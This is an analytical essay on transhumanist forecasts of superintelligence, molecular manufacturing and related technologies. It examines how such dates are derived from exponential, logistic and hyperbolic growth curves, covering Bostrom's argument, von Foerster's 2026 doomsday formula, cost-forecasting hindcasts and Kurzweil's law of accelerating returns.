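# Transhumanist forecasts of radical technology within a century, and the arguments behind their dates

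## What transhumanists forecast, and the technologies the forecasts rest on

Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and restricted intelligence. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley and the outlook to the Enlightenment. The organised movement is much more recent, and its umbrella body, the World Transhumanist Association, dates from 1998.

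Much of transhumanism is an ethical position that a person can hold without any opinion about dates. Bostrom notes that it does not depend on the most radical technologies being feasible. But transhumanist writers have also made bold forecasts. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) reported that "the vast majority of transhumanists" expected superintelligence and nanotechnology in less than a hundred years, and that many expected both well within the first third of the century (before about 2033). Close to a hundred people had contributed to the document, which he meant as a consensus statement of the movement's basic ideas.

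Bostrom posted an earlier draft of the passage to a mailing list in August 1998, under the heading *FAQ* (1998). That draft has only "most transhumanists" in the same place. He told the list that he had found the questions about evidence and timing hard to answer in a few paragraphs, and that he was not satisfied with his replies. Neither version cites a survey, so the sentence is a well-placed insider's impression of what his colleagues believed. Their belief is weak evidence that the forecast is right, and the case for it depends mainly on the arguments Bostrom gives beside it.

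### The technologies

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which outdo any single person at some tasks but are not intellects, and which do much worse than a person at other tasks, such as holding a conversation. A human mind that only ran a thousand times faster would be a "weak" superintelligence. A "strong" one would also think better, as a human thinks better than a dog, no matter how fast the dog's brain runs. Human-level AI is a lower bar, requiring only a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do.

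Molecular manufacturing, or molecular nanotechnology, means building objects to atomic specification with programmable molecular machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His central device was the assembler, a computer-controlled, submicroscopic robot arm that would add molecules to a workpiece one at a time. The ribosome in living cells does something similar when it builds proteins from amino acids in a specified order. Assemblers could also copy themselves, so they would be cheap to produce in large numbers. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) dropped the self-copying machines as needlessly complex and described desktop factories instead. A 10-kilogram factory would make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less.

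Most laboratories use "nanotechnology" in a broader sense that includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning microscopes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, distinguishes these technologies from atomically precise manufacturing because they do not allow programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see. A new nanotechnology product, such as a coating, therefore does not fulfil a forecast of molecular manufacturing.

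Brain emulation, or uploading, means running a software copy of a particular brain. The usual proposal is to scan the brain's connections, perhaps slice by slice under an electron microscope, and then run the same computations on a machine. This requires a scan of some 100 billion neurons, a working model of each type of neuron, and a very powerful computer. A more gradual version would replace neurons one at a time with artificial ones. Bostrom thinks doing this for a whole brain would almost certainly require molecular nanotechnology.

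Longevity escape velocity is the state in which medicine adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that it stops falling as they age. This does not require a cure for ageing, and a forecast of it is a forecast of how quickly treatments will improve.

"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. In general it means a point at which technological change becomes too fast for present-day humans to follow. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, for the point that ever-accelerating progress seemed to be approaching. Later writers usually mean something narrower, the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better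 than people at all such work could design a better machine, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Some add that nobody can know anything about what comes afterwards. Bostrom points out that this claim needs its own argument, since a change can be abrupt and still be predictable. He also notes that transhumanists differ widely on how probable a singularity is.

Superintelligence and molecular manufacturing would make many other technologies possible. In the 1998 draft, Bostrom reasons that people who had both could cheaply make most structures that physical law allows. They could then upload brains, colonise space with self-replicating probes and revive cryonics patients, who were frozen after legal death in the hope of later repair. Superintelligent machines would do the research, and molecular machines would build the resulting designs. Each technology would also help develop the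 other. Bostrom expects mature nanotechnology to yield compact computers running at 10^21 operations per second (ops) or more, ten thousand times his high estimate of 10^17 for the human brain, and specialised engineering AI to speed up the design of molecular products.

The date in a forecast of uploading or the control of ageing is often based on a forecast about the two enabling technologies, so a delay in those technologies would delay the applications too. Dates set this way also depend on Bostrom's claim that the applications would follow "swiftly". In the same document, he says biotechnology usually takes ten years to go from proof of concept to commercial success. For the applications to arrive faster than that, superintelligent researchers would have to speed up testing as well as discovery.

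### The argument for a century

Bostrom's case for expecting both technologies this century has four steps:

1. Physical law permits them.
2. Design studies show routes by which engineers could reach them.
3. There are several independent routes, so one blocked route does not end the attempt.
4. Current trends suggest that the work will not take much longer than a few decades.

For molecular manufacturing, the claim about physical law rests on *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book in which Drexler calculates how such machines would behave. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that nobody had yet pointed to a significant error in its calculations. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, asserted that non-biological assemblers were impossible, but in 2005 Bostrom still knew of no published technical critique that had found a serious flaw. A US National Research Council committee was more reserved.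 Drexler quotes its 2006 finding that quantities such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

The proposals for reaching these technologies are concrete, but all start far from the goal. For molecular manufacturing, the problem is how to build the first assembler without already having one. One approach would start with microscopes that can move atoms, which two IBM physicists used in 1989 to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. Another would use synthetic chemistry to make building blocks that assemble themselves into machine parts. A third would use ribosomes or DNA. To build superintelligence, researchers might copy the brain's learning rules, use genetic algorithms and the older methods of AI, or upload a person and then speed up and improve the copy.

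Having several routes to a technology makes success more likely, but how much more depends on whether the routes are independent. Suppose there are three, each with a 30% chance of success within the century. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three run into the same obstacle, the chance stays close to 30%. Some obstacles are shared. Every route to an assembler has to end in a machine that places reactive molecules reliably and under program control, and every route to superintelligence needs enough computing power. Bostrom asserts that the routes are independent but doesn't argue for it in detail.

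The argument's dates come only from the trends, chiefly an estimate that science and technology double about every 15 years. Bostrom concludes that the expected changes will come in the twenty-first century unless the trends abruptly reverse.

Bostrom concedes that one can often give good grounds for thinking a technology will eventually arrive, but usually only "informed guesses" about how long it will take. The Moon landing came sooner than most people had expected, while fusion energy was still out of reach after half a century of anticipation. He says timing is hard to predict because engineers meet obstacles that nobody foresaw, and because the pace of the work depends on funding, which depends on politics and the economy. Believers like to quote failed predictions such as Wilbur Wright's supposed remark in 1901 that nobody would master flight for a thousand years, but Bostrom observes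 that one could draw up an equally long list of promised breakthroughs that never came.

Drexler gave much the same answer when Senator Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010. He said he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but did not know how to calculate how fast a research programme would progress. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson turns this into an objection. He accepts Drexler's main conclusions about what molecular machines could do, but argues that they are consistent with technology growing at its present rate for another few centuries before it reaches the limits Drexler describes, and also with growth slowing tenfold and continuing for millennia. *Nanosystems* could therefore be entirely correct without giving any reason to expect an assembler by 2100.

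### The dated forecasts

Many writers have nonetheless named years. Bostrom lists the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and himself among those who have argued that human-level AI could arrive in the first half of this century. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More, a founder of the movement, credits the popularity of the word "singularity" to the 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who wrote *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), renamed himself FM-2030 and looked forward to a time around 2030 when people would no longer age.

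Drexler was more reluctant to give dates. A journalist at MIT Technology Review summarises his books as promising results "in a few decades". According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, he didn't make his clearest early statement on timing until 1994.

| Author and year | What the author forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
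| Moravec, 1988 | Computers with the processing power of a human brain | About 2010 for a supercomputer, about 2030 for a personal computer |
| Vinge, 1993, quoted by Bostrom | "The technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | "Within thirty years", so by 2023 |
| Drexler, 1994, reported by the Foresight Institute | Molecular manufacturing | 20 years as the cautious assumption for anyone counting on the benefits (2014); 10 years for anyone worried that a competitor will get there first (2004) |
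| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence, in the sense defined above | A "case for believing" in arrival by about 2033; in 2008, a probability below 50% |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine that can pass for human in conversation | 2029 |
| Bostrom, 2003, reporting "a common guess" among insiders | The first assembler | About 2018, give or take a decade |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, as a profound transformation of human capability | 2045 |
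| Kurzweil, 2005, reported by the Foresight Institute | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 as the most likely year |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Human-level AI and the singularity | 2029 and 2045, unchanged |

The entries concern different questions, so it would be a mistake to average them. Moravec's dates are for hardware, and a computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without software to match. Vinge wrote of the *means* to create superhuman intelligence, which for him could include large computer networks or people closely joined to computers, while Good had a single machine in mind. Drexler's two figures are planning assumptions for readers with different worries, and each is conservative in its own way.

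The forecasts also differ in confidence. Good's "more probable than not" commits him to little more than even odds. Bostrom's 1998 paper sounds more confident than he was, as he later said. In the abstract he sets out to outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He then argues that the hardware would probably exist by 2025 and that neuroscience might supply the principles for the software by about 2012. In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. He still thought the possibility serious, but overall he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%, so anyone who had cited the paper as a prediction for that date had misread it.

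Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims: that a technology is possible, that it will probably arrive within a century, and that it will probably arrive by a named year. Bostrom makes or reports all three about molecular manufacturing. He calls its possibility in principle "fairly well established", says the vast majority of transhumanists expect it within a hundred years, and repeats the insiders' guess of 2018, but warns that it could arrive much later.

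Physics and chemistry can support the claim that these technologies are possible, but not a claim about when they will arrive. A forecaster who says "within a century" must also assume that funding will continue, that no obstacle will delay the work for generations, and that civilisation will survive. Bostrom thought it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster before humans become posthuman at less than 20%, although some of the disasters he feared would come from these same technologies and so would not stop them from arriving.

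To name a year, a forecaster also needs a quantity to measure, an estimate of the level at which the technology will arrive, and an estimate of how fast the quantity will grow to that level. If the technology hasn't arrived by that year, at least one of these was wrong, but the technology may be no less possible than before.

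## How a growth curve is turned into a date

Most of the dates in this field come from the same calculation. A forecaster fits a curve to the past values of some growing quantity, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and extends it into the future. The forecast date is the year the curve reaches a threshold, the value at which the forecaster expects the technology to arrive.

The curve is usually exponential, logistic or hyperbolic. All three can fit the same past data closely but give very different dates.

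### Exponential growth

An exponentially growing quantity increases by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. If T is this doubling time, then

date = start + T × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The number of doublings between the present value and the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the present value. Suppose that in 2000 some technology needs computers 1,000 times as powerful as the ones available, and that computing power doubles every 18 months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so the technology should arrive about 15 years later, in 2015.

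Suppose the forecaster set the threshold too low by a factor of a thousand, and the technology really needs computers a million times as powerful. That takes another ten doublings, which moves the date by only 15 years, to 2030. People who forecast from computing power can therefore be very unsure about the threshold and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. The range is much wider for a quantity that doubles slowly. With a doubling time of 15 years, the same error would move the date by 150 years.

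An error in the doubling time changes the predicted wait by the same proportion. If computing power doubled every two years rather than every 18 months, ten doublings would take 20 years instead of 15, and twenty would take 40 instead of 30. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, so a forecast twenty doublings ahead depends on whatever has driven the growth so far continuing to drive it until the quantity is about a million times larger.

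### Science that doubles every 15 years

Bostrom bases his case for this century on the exponential growth of science as a whole, which he says doubles every 15 years. He took the figure from Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of scientific growth, and he traces the trend back to the late nineteenth century or earlier. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, he writes that proving him wrong would take "an abrupt reversal of current trends, an unexpected deceleration".

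If the amount of science kept doubling every 15 years, it would double about 6.7 times in a century and end up roughly 100 times as large.

But Bostrom doesn't give a threshold, and the formula gives no date without one. To date the first molecular assembler this way, he would need to know how much science it takes to build one. If it takes ten times as much as there was in 2003, the date is about 2053. A hundred times as much would put it at about 2103, and a thousand times as much in the 2150s. Expecting the assembler by 2100 amounts to assuming it takes less than about 90 times the science of 2003. That could well be true, but the doubling of science is no evidence for it, because scientists could publish a hundred times as many papers without solving the particular problems that stand in the way of an assembler.

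The doubling time is also uncertain. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) gave a range of 10 to 20 years for the period since the Second World War. Over a century, a quantity that doubles every 20 years grows by a factor of 32, while one that doubles every 10 years grows by a factor of 1,024.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) made a more careful measurement in *Growth rates of modern science*. They counted publications in four large databases and fitted curves to the cumulative total, which runs from 1670 to 2018 in the database with the longest coverage. The other three start later, so the researchers estimated the missing early years statistically, which makes the early results less certain. A single exponential gives growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years. Letting the growth rate differ between periods gave a much better fit. The last column of the table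 shows what each rate would produce if it lasted a century.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in a century at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | 17-fold |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | about 240-fold |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | 41-fold |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | about 140-fold |

Bostrom's figure of 15 years fairly describes the half-century before he wrote. But the rate has changed substantially several times. It fell by about a third after 1881, and anyone extrapolating from that year would have been far too optimistic about the next 70 years, which brought two depressions and two world wars. The deceleration that Bostrom calls unexpected would therefore have a precedent. If science returned to its pre-1809 pace, it would grow 17-fold in a century instead of 140-fold.

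The number of papers, which has been doubling every 14 years, is also closer to a measure of scientific activity than of progress. Bostrom wrote in 1997 that "scientific knowledge" doubles, but researchers can split one result into several papers, and papers differ greatly in quality. Bornmann and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether usable knowledge grows as fast as the number of papers. They also cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that individual scientists do not publish more than their predecessors did, after adjusting for co-authorship. The number of papers has therefore grown mostly because there are more scientists.

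### Growth that levels off

If science grows by adding scientists, it cannot keep growing exponentially for long. Suppose that one person in a thousand is a researcher and the population stays constant. A hundredfold increase would make one person in ten a researcher. Another hundredfold increase would require ten researchers for every person alive. With a doubling time of 14 years, science would reach that point in less than two centuries. Machines could join the workforce and remove this limit, but a forecaster can't assume that while estimating when such machines will arrive.

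Bornmann and colleagues report that in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price proposed that science grows exponentially at first and then approaches an upper limit, with its growth rate falling throughout. They find this more plausible than endless growth because the people and money available for research are limited. Bostrom cites the 1986 edition of the same book for the growth rate but leaves out Price's view that it would not last.

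The usual formula for growth of this kind is the logistic curve:

value after t years = C ÷ (1 + (C/y₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

Here y₀ is the starting value, C is the ceiling, and T is the doubling time while the quantity is far below the ceiling. The percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling. It is 99% of its original value when the quantity is at 1% of the ceiling, and 50% when the quantity is at half the ceiling.

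Early data can't show whether growth has a ceiling. The following table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves, all starting at 1 with an initial doubling time of 15 years.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 75 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 105 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 150 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 180 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
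| 210 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After 75 years of observations, the largest gap between the curves is 3%. Few historical records are accurate enough to reveal a gap that small, and fitting an exponential to the data hides most of it because the fitted growth rate comes out slightly lower. But the exponential reaches a threshold of 2,000 after about 165 years and the logistic with the higher ceiling after about 169, while the logistic with the lower ceiling never reaches it.

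Bornmann and colleagues tested Price's idea by comparing how well different curves fit the data, using a statistical score on which lower is better. For all publications together, a single exponential scored 2,019 and a logistic 2,206, so they rejected the logistic. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the logistic scored slightly better in the physical and technical sciences (3,331 against 3,346). For all publications, both single curves also did far worse than exponentials whose rate changes from period to period, the best of which scored about −550. Even if the single exponential had clearly fit better, that would show only that science is not yet close to a ceiling, and one could still exist.

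A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a ceiling too soon. When growth has barely begun to slow, small errors in the last few data points can greatly change the estimated ceiling, and a temporary slowdown, such as the one between 1881 and 1952, can look like the approach to a limit.

### One S-curve after another

Defenders of exponential forecasts reasonably reply that a ceiling usually applies to one way of doing something, and that engineers look for another way as they get close to it. Vacuum tubes could get only so small, but engineers had transistors by the time that mattered. Each technology follows its own S-curve (another name for the logistic curve), but performance can keep growing across the whole sequence of technologies.

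If a new technology takes over every 50 years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, then over several centuries the measured quantity grows tenfold every 50 years, or doubles about every 15 years. On a logarithmic scale, the whole history looks like a slightly wavy straight line. The quantity therefore need not level off just because each technology does.

But the total keeps growing only if each successor arrives on time and brings a large enough improvement. If the next one takes 100 years instead of 50, the doubling time over that period is 30 years, and a date calculated with 15 years will be badly wrong. The wavy line shows that earlier successors arrived. To argue that the next one will too, a forecaster has to name a candidate and explain why it should work.

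The reply that a new S-curve takes over when an old one levels off is also more plausible for some quantities than for others. It is plausible for computing, because users care only about the result of a calculation and almost any physical device can produce it. It is less plausible for the number of scientists, because the supply of people is limited however they are organised. The publication record is ambiguous. Growth slowed after 1881 and then recovered, which fits the reply, but Bornmann and colleagues attribute the slowdown to economic crises and wars, and they consider a chain of S-shaped segments implausible for this data. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns depends on the reply, and the physicist Theodore Modis has fitted a logistic curve to much the same kind of history.

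### A curve that reaches infinity

An exponential curve gets very large but never becomes infinite. A hyperbolic curve does, and on a definite date. Its percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so that every doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next 16, the next 8 and so on, then all the doublings together take 64 years, however many there are. The simplest formula for such growth is

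value = K ÷ (t* − t)

where t is the year, K is a constant and t* is the year in which the formula has to divide by zero.

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They argued that humans, unlike other species, can communicate and cooperate, and that this could let a human population grow faster than exponentially. Their formula was

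population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The number 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. That day would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, so he probably picked the exact day as a joke.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Annual growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% |

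The formula's estimate was 11% too high for 2000 and more than three times the actual population for 2020. An exponential would have been much closer. Starting from three billion people in 1960 and growing at 2% a year, it would have given 9.8 billion for 2020, about 25% too many.

Birth rates were enough to show in 1960 that the formula would fail before its final date. Countries with very high birth rates have only about 50 births a year for every thousand people, so the world's population can't grow by much more than 5% a year even if nobody dies. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 2007 onwards. But nobody could tell from the data how long before 2007 the population would stop following the curve.

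The population followed the curve rather well for a while. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. The population began to lag behind the formula in about 1993. But Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in the same article, puts the peak in the population's growth rate in the early 1960s, almost as soon as the paper came out. After that break in the trend, the totals took some thirty years to fall below the curve because the population had started out above the formula's value and was still about a tenth above it in 1980. A forecaster who only checks whether the latest total is close to the curve may miss a break in the trend for decades.

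The break came because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. For centuries, larger and more capable populations had grown faster, but that pattern ended in the second half of the twentieth century, as more children survived and parents chose smaller families. No shortage of food or space caused this decline, so a forecaster who had put a ceiling into the formula because of expected shortages would have had the wrong reason for the slowdown and probably the wrong date.

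Specialists who commented around the time the date passed thought better of the mathematics than of how von Foerster used it. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says the model fits the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Javier Birchenall also regards the formula as a valid description of faster-than-exponential growth, but he wrote in *Science* that the mistake was to turn a temporary demographic pattern into a timeless law.

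Von Foerster may not have made this mistake in earnest. His date assumed that the population would keep growing as it had for the past two millennia, and *Time* magazine reported soon afterwards that he did not expect an infinite number of people. On this reading, he used the absurd result to argue that something had to change. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a population control modelled on the thermostat, which could work by heavily taxing families with more than two children. An infinite value in a formula is usually best understood as a sign that the formula will stop applying before that point.

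Hyperbolic curves are nonetheless attractive for dating a singularity, because they give a precise year almost regardless of the threshold the forecaster chooses. Von Foerster's formula reaches 30 billion people in late 2020 and 30 trillion in November 2026. A thousandfold error in the threshold therefore moves the date by only six years, and at still higher thresholds it moves the date by days. But the date depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, and in 1960 the population growth rate was about to start falling. Whether growth will keep accelerating is also a question for the hyperbolic curves that some economists have fitted to world output.

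### Tests on real technologies

The world population forecast is a single, famous failure, so it doesn't show how well extrapolation works in general. Researchers test that by hindcasting. They make a forecast using only the data up to some past year, then compare it with what happened afterwards.

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. These included a generalised Moore's law, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their findings. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind", and the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year. Leaving aside the error at the start,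 doubling the length of a forecast therefore roughly quadruples its logarithmic error.

If Wright's law is correct, costs fall because people make more of the product, not because time passes, so forecasting a date also requires forecasting production. In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart, because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially, and in that case both give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested both laws and found Wright's law only slightly better. It also found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, so agreement between them is little reason to trust a forecast.

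The most useful test here is by Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They started with cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly been getting cheaper, including transistors, solar panels, many industrial chemicals, beer and milk. For each technology and every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from only six years of data and then forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

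Their model treats progress as a random walk with a trend. The logarithm of the cost falls by a certain amount in an average year, and each year also brings a random shock whose effect is permanent. A bad year is not made up later, so the errors accumulate. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend wrongly in the first place, and it dominates when someone forecasts far ahead from a short record.

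The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes the shocks add up faster. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model described the errors well, and they could attach probabilities to a forecast instead of giving a single number.

Their main example is solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year. They imagine a rival technology that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose price stays constant. Ordinary extrapolation predicts that solar will become cheaper than the rival in 2024. Their formula puts the probability that solar is cheaper at about 10% in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 78% in 2033. The 2024 date is therefore the middle of a range easily 15 years wide, even though the crossing is only 11 years ahead and the forecast draws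 on 33 years of data.

The cost of transistors fell about five times as fast as that of solar panels, while the yearly shocks were less than twice as large. At 20 years ahead, the same formula therefore gives a typical error in the date of about four years for transistors and about twelve for solar panels. This supports forecasting computer hardware from its past trend, at least over a couple of decades.

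It supports the FAQ's argument much less, because technologies improve at such different rates. In this data, the cost of DNA sequencing halved about every ten months, the cost of transistors about every 17 months, and the cost of milk about every 35 years. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become more expensive. An average doubling time for science and technology as a whole is almost no help in predicting the progress of any one of these, and there is no reason to think it would be more help with an assembler.

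The results probably make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, and dropped the 13 that were not, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although there are few data at those horizons. On the other hand, the forecasts used only six years of data so that there would be many to test, and forecasts based on longer records were more accurate. Experts are not obviously a better guide, since their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

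The tests justify forecasts up to about 20 years ahead. That limit was partly arbitrary, and when Farmer and Lafond removed it and used forecasts of up to 73 years, their results hardly changed. But only one of the 53 records, the price of milk in the United States, is long enough to test a forecast of more than 34 years. Computers are another reason for caution because they have improved faster than exponentially over longer periods. Farmer and Lafond take this to mean that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

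All the technologies in these tests were products that people could already buy. The researchers asked how much cheaper a transistor or a solar panel would become, and past prices provide both a trend and a measure of its reliability. A molecular assembler has no price history, so nobody can run the same test on it. A forecaster can use the price of computing to estimate when a machine with a certain amount of processing power will be affordable, with an error of perhaps several years. But predicting when a machine will be intelligent also requires choosing how much processing power intelligence needs, and the hindcasts did not test anyone's ability to do that.

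## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that the rate of progress of any evolutionary process, including technology, grows exponentially. He offers it as an explanation of what drives past trends, and a trend is better evidence about the future if the forecaster can explain it. He set out the law in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and based *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on it.

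### The premises

The essay has four main premises:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next stage.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as speed and cost-effectiveness, therefore grow exponentially.
3. Success attracts resources. As computers become more cost-effective, people spend more on developing them, and this raises the growth rate itself.
4. A paradigm, meaning a particular method of solving a problem, improves exponentially only until it nears its limits. Then another paradigm replaces it.

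Computers help engineers build better computers. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), Kurzweil points out that the first computer designers worked on paper, while later designers use existing computers to work out many details of the next ones. He sees the same feedback in biology, where DNA gave evolution a way to record its results. He says that "order", or information that fits a purpose, grows in both cases. But he gives no way to measure this fit, so nobody can check whether the order in living things has grown exponentially.

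Kurzweil says the law applies to all technology, although he can measure it precisely only in information technologies. The broad claim is hard to reconcile with coal and nuclear electricity, neither of which has become cheaper in the long run. A law restricted to information technologies is much easier to defend, but it would cover medicine or manufacturing only to the extent that they become information technologies, as Kurzweil expects.

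Spending on computers has grown. The industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and Kurzweil put its 2005 revenue at more than a trillion dollars. But once computing takes up a large share of the world economy, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the economy itself.

The idea that new paradigms replace old ones comes mostly from computing, where Kurzweil counts five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He argues that successors arrive on time because the next technology is usually already in use in some niche when the old one nears its limit, as transistors were in portable radios around 1960. An article in Communications of the ACM describes how many businesses switch to a younger technology once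 the old one has passed the midpoint of its S-curve. Businesses therefore have good reason to look for a successor, but whether they find one also depends on physics, and four replacements in one field are not many to generalise from.

### The equations

Kurzweil's model of computing has three quantities: the computing power that a fixed sum buys (V), the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and yearly spending on computation (N). He first leaves spending out and makes two assumptions:

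V = C₁ × W

yearly increase in W = C₂ × V

In Kurzweil's model, computing power equals knowledge times a constant, C₁, and knowledge grows at a rate equal to computing power times another constant, C₂. Knowledge therefore grows by a constant percentage each year, so both quantities grow exponentially.

But Kurzweil had noticed that computing was growing faster than that. By his count, the power that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. So he adds spending, which grows exponentially on its own:

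yearly increase in W = C₂ × N × V

The percentage growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it also rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth, which is extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil argues that computing attracts more money *because* it has become more cost-effective, but in this equation the growth in spending depends only on time, not on how well computers perform. If spending instead rose in proportion to V, the yearly increase in W would be proportional to W², and growth would be hyperbolic, with W becoming infinite at a finite date. If spending responded more weakly to V, W would still become infinite, but later.

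The results depend just as much on the assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative because one innovation often multiplies the effect of another. But engineers may find the easy improvements first. The table shows the results if computing power grows only with the square root of knowledge.

| Computing power | Spending | Resulting growth of computing power |
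|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square root of knowledge | Constant | Linear: the same amount every year |
| Proportional to the square root of knowledge | Grows exponentially | Exponential in the long run |
| Proportional to knowledge | Constant | Exponential |
| Proportional to knowledge | Grows exponentially | Double exponential, always finite |
| Proportional to knowledge | Proportional to computing power | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

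Two of these cases give exponential growth. In one, better computers are enough to sustain it, while in the other, improvements get harder to find and growing budgets make up for it. Computer prices would look much the same in either case, so the price record cannot confirm that technology accelerates because advances help produce further advances. If growth depends on rising budgets, it will slow when budgets grow more slowly.

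Kurzweil's algebra also contains a slip. The solution he prints simplifies to a constant raised to the power of t², which means that the growth rate rises by the same amount each year. In a double exponential, it would rise by the same percentage. The slip does not affect his dates, because he calculates them from another formula, fitted to twentieth-century machines, which really is a double exponential:

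calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2050 | about 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | about 10^58 | 4 months |

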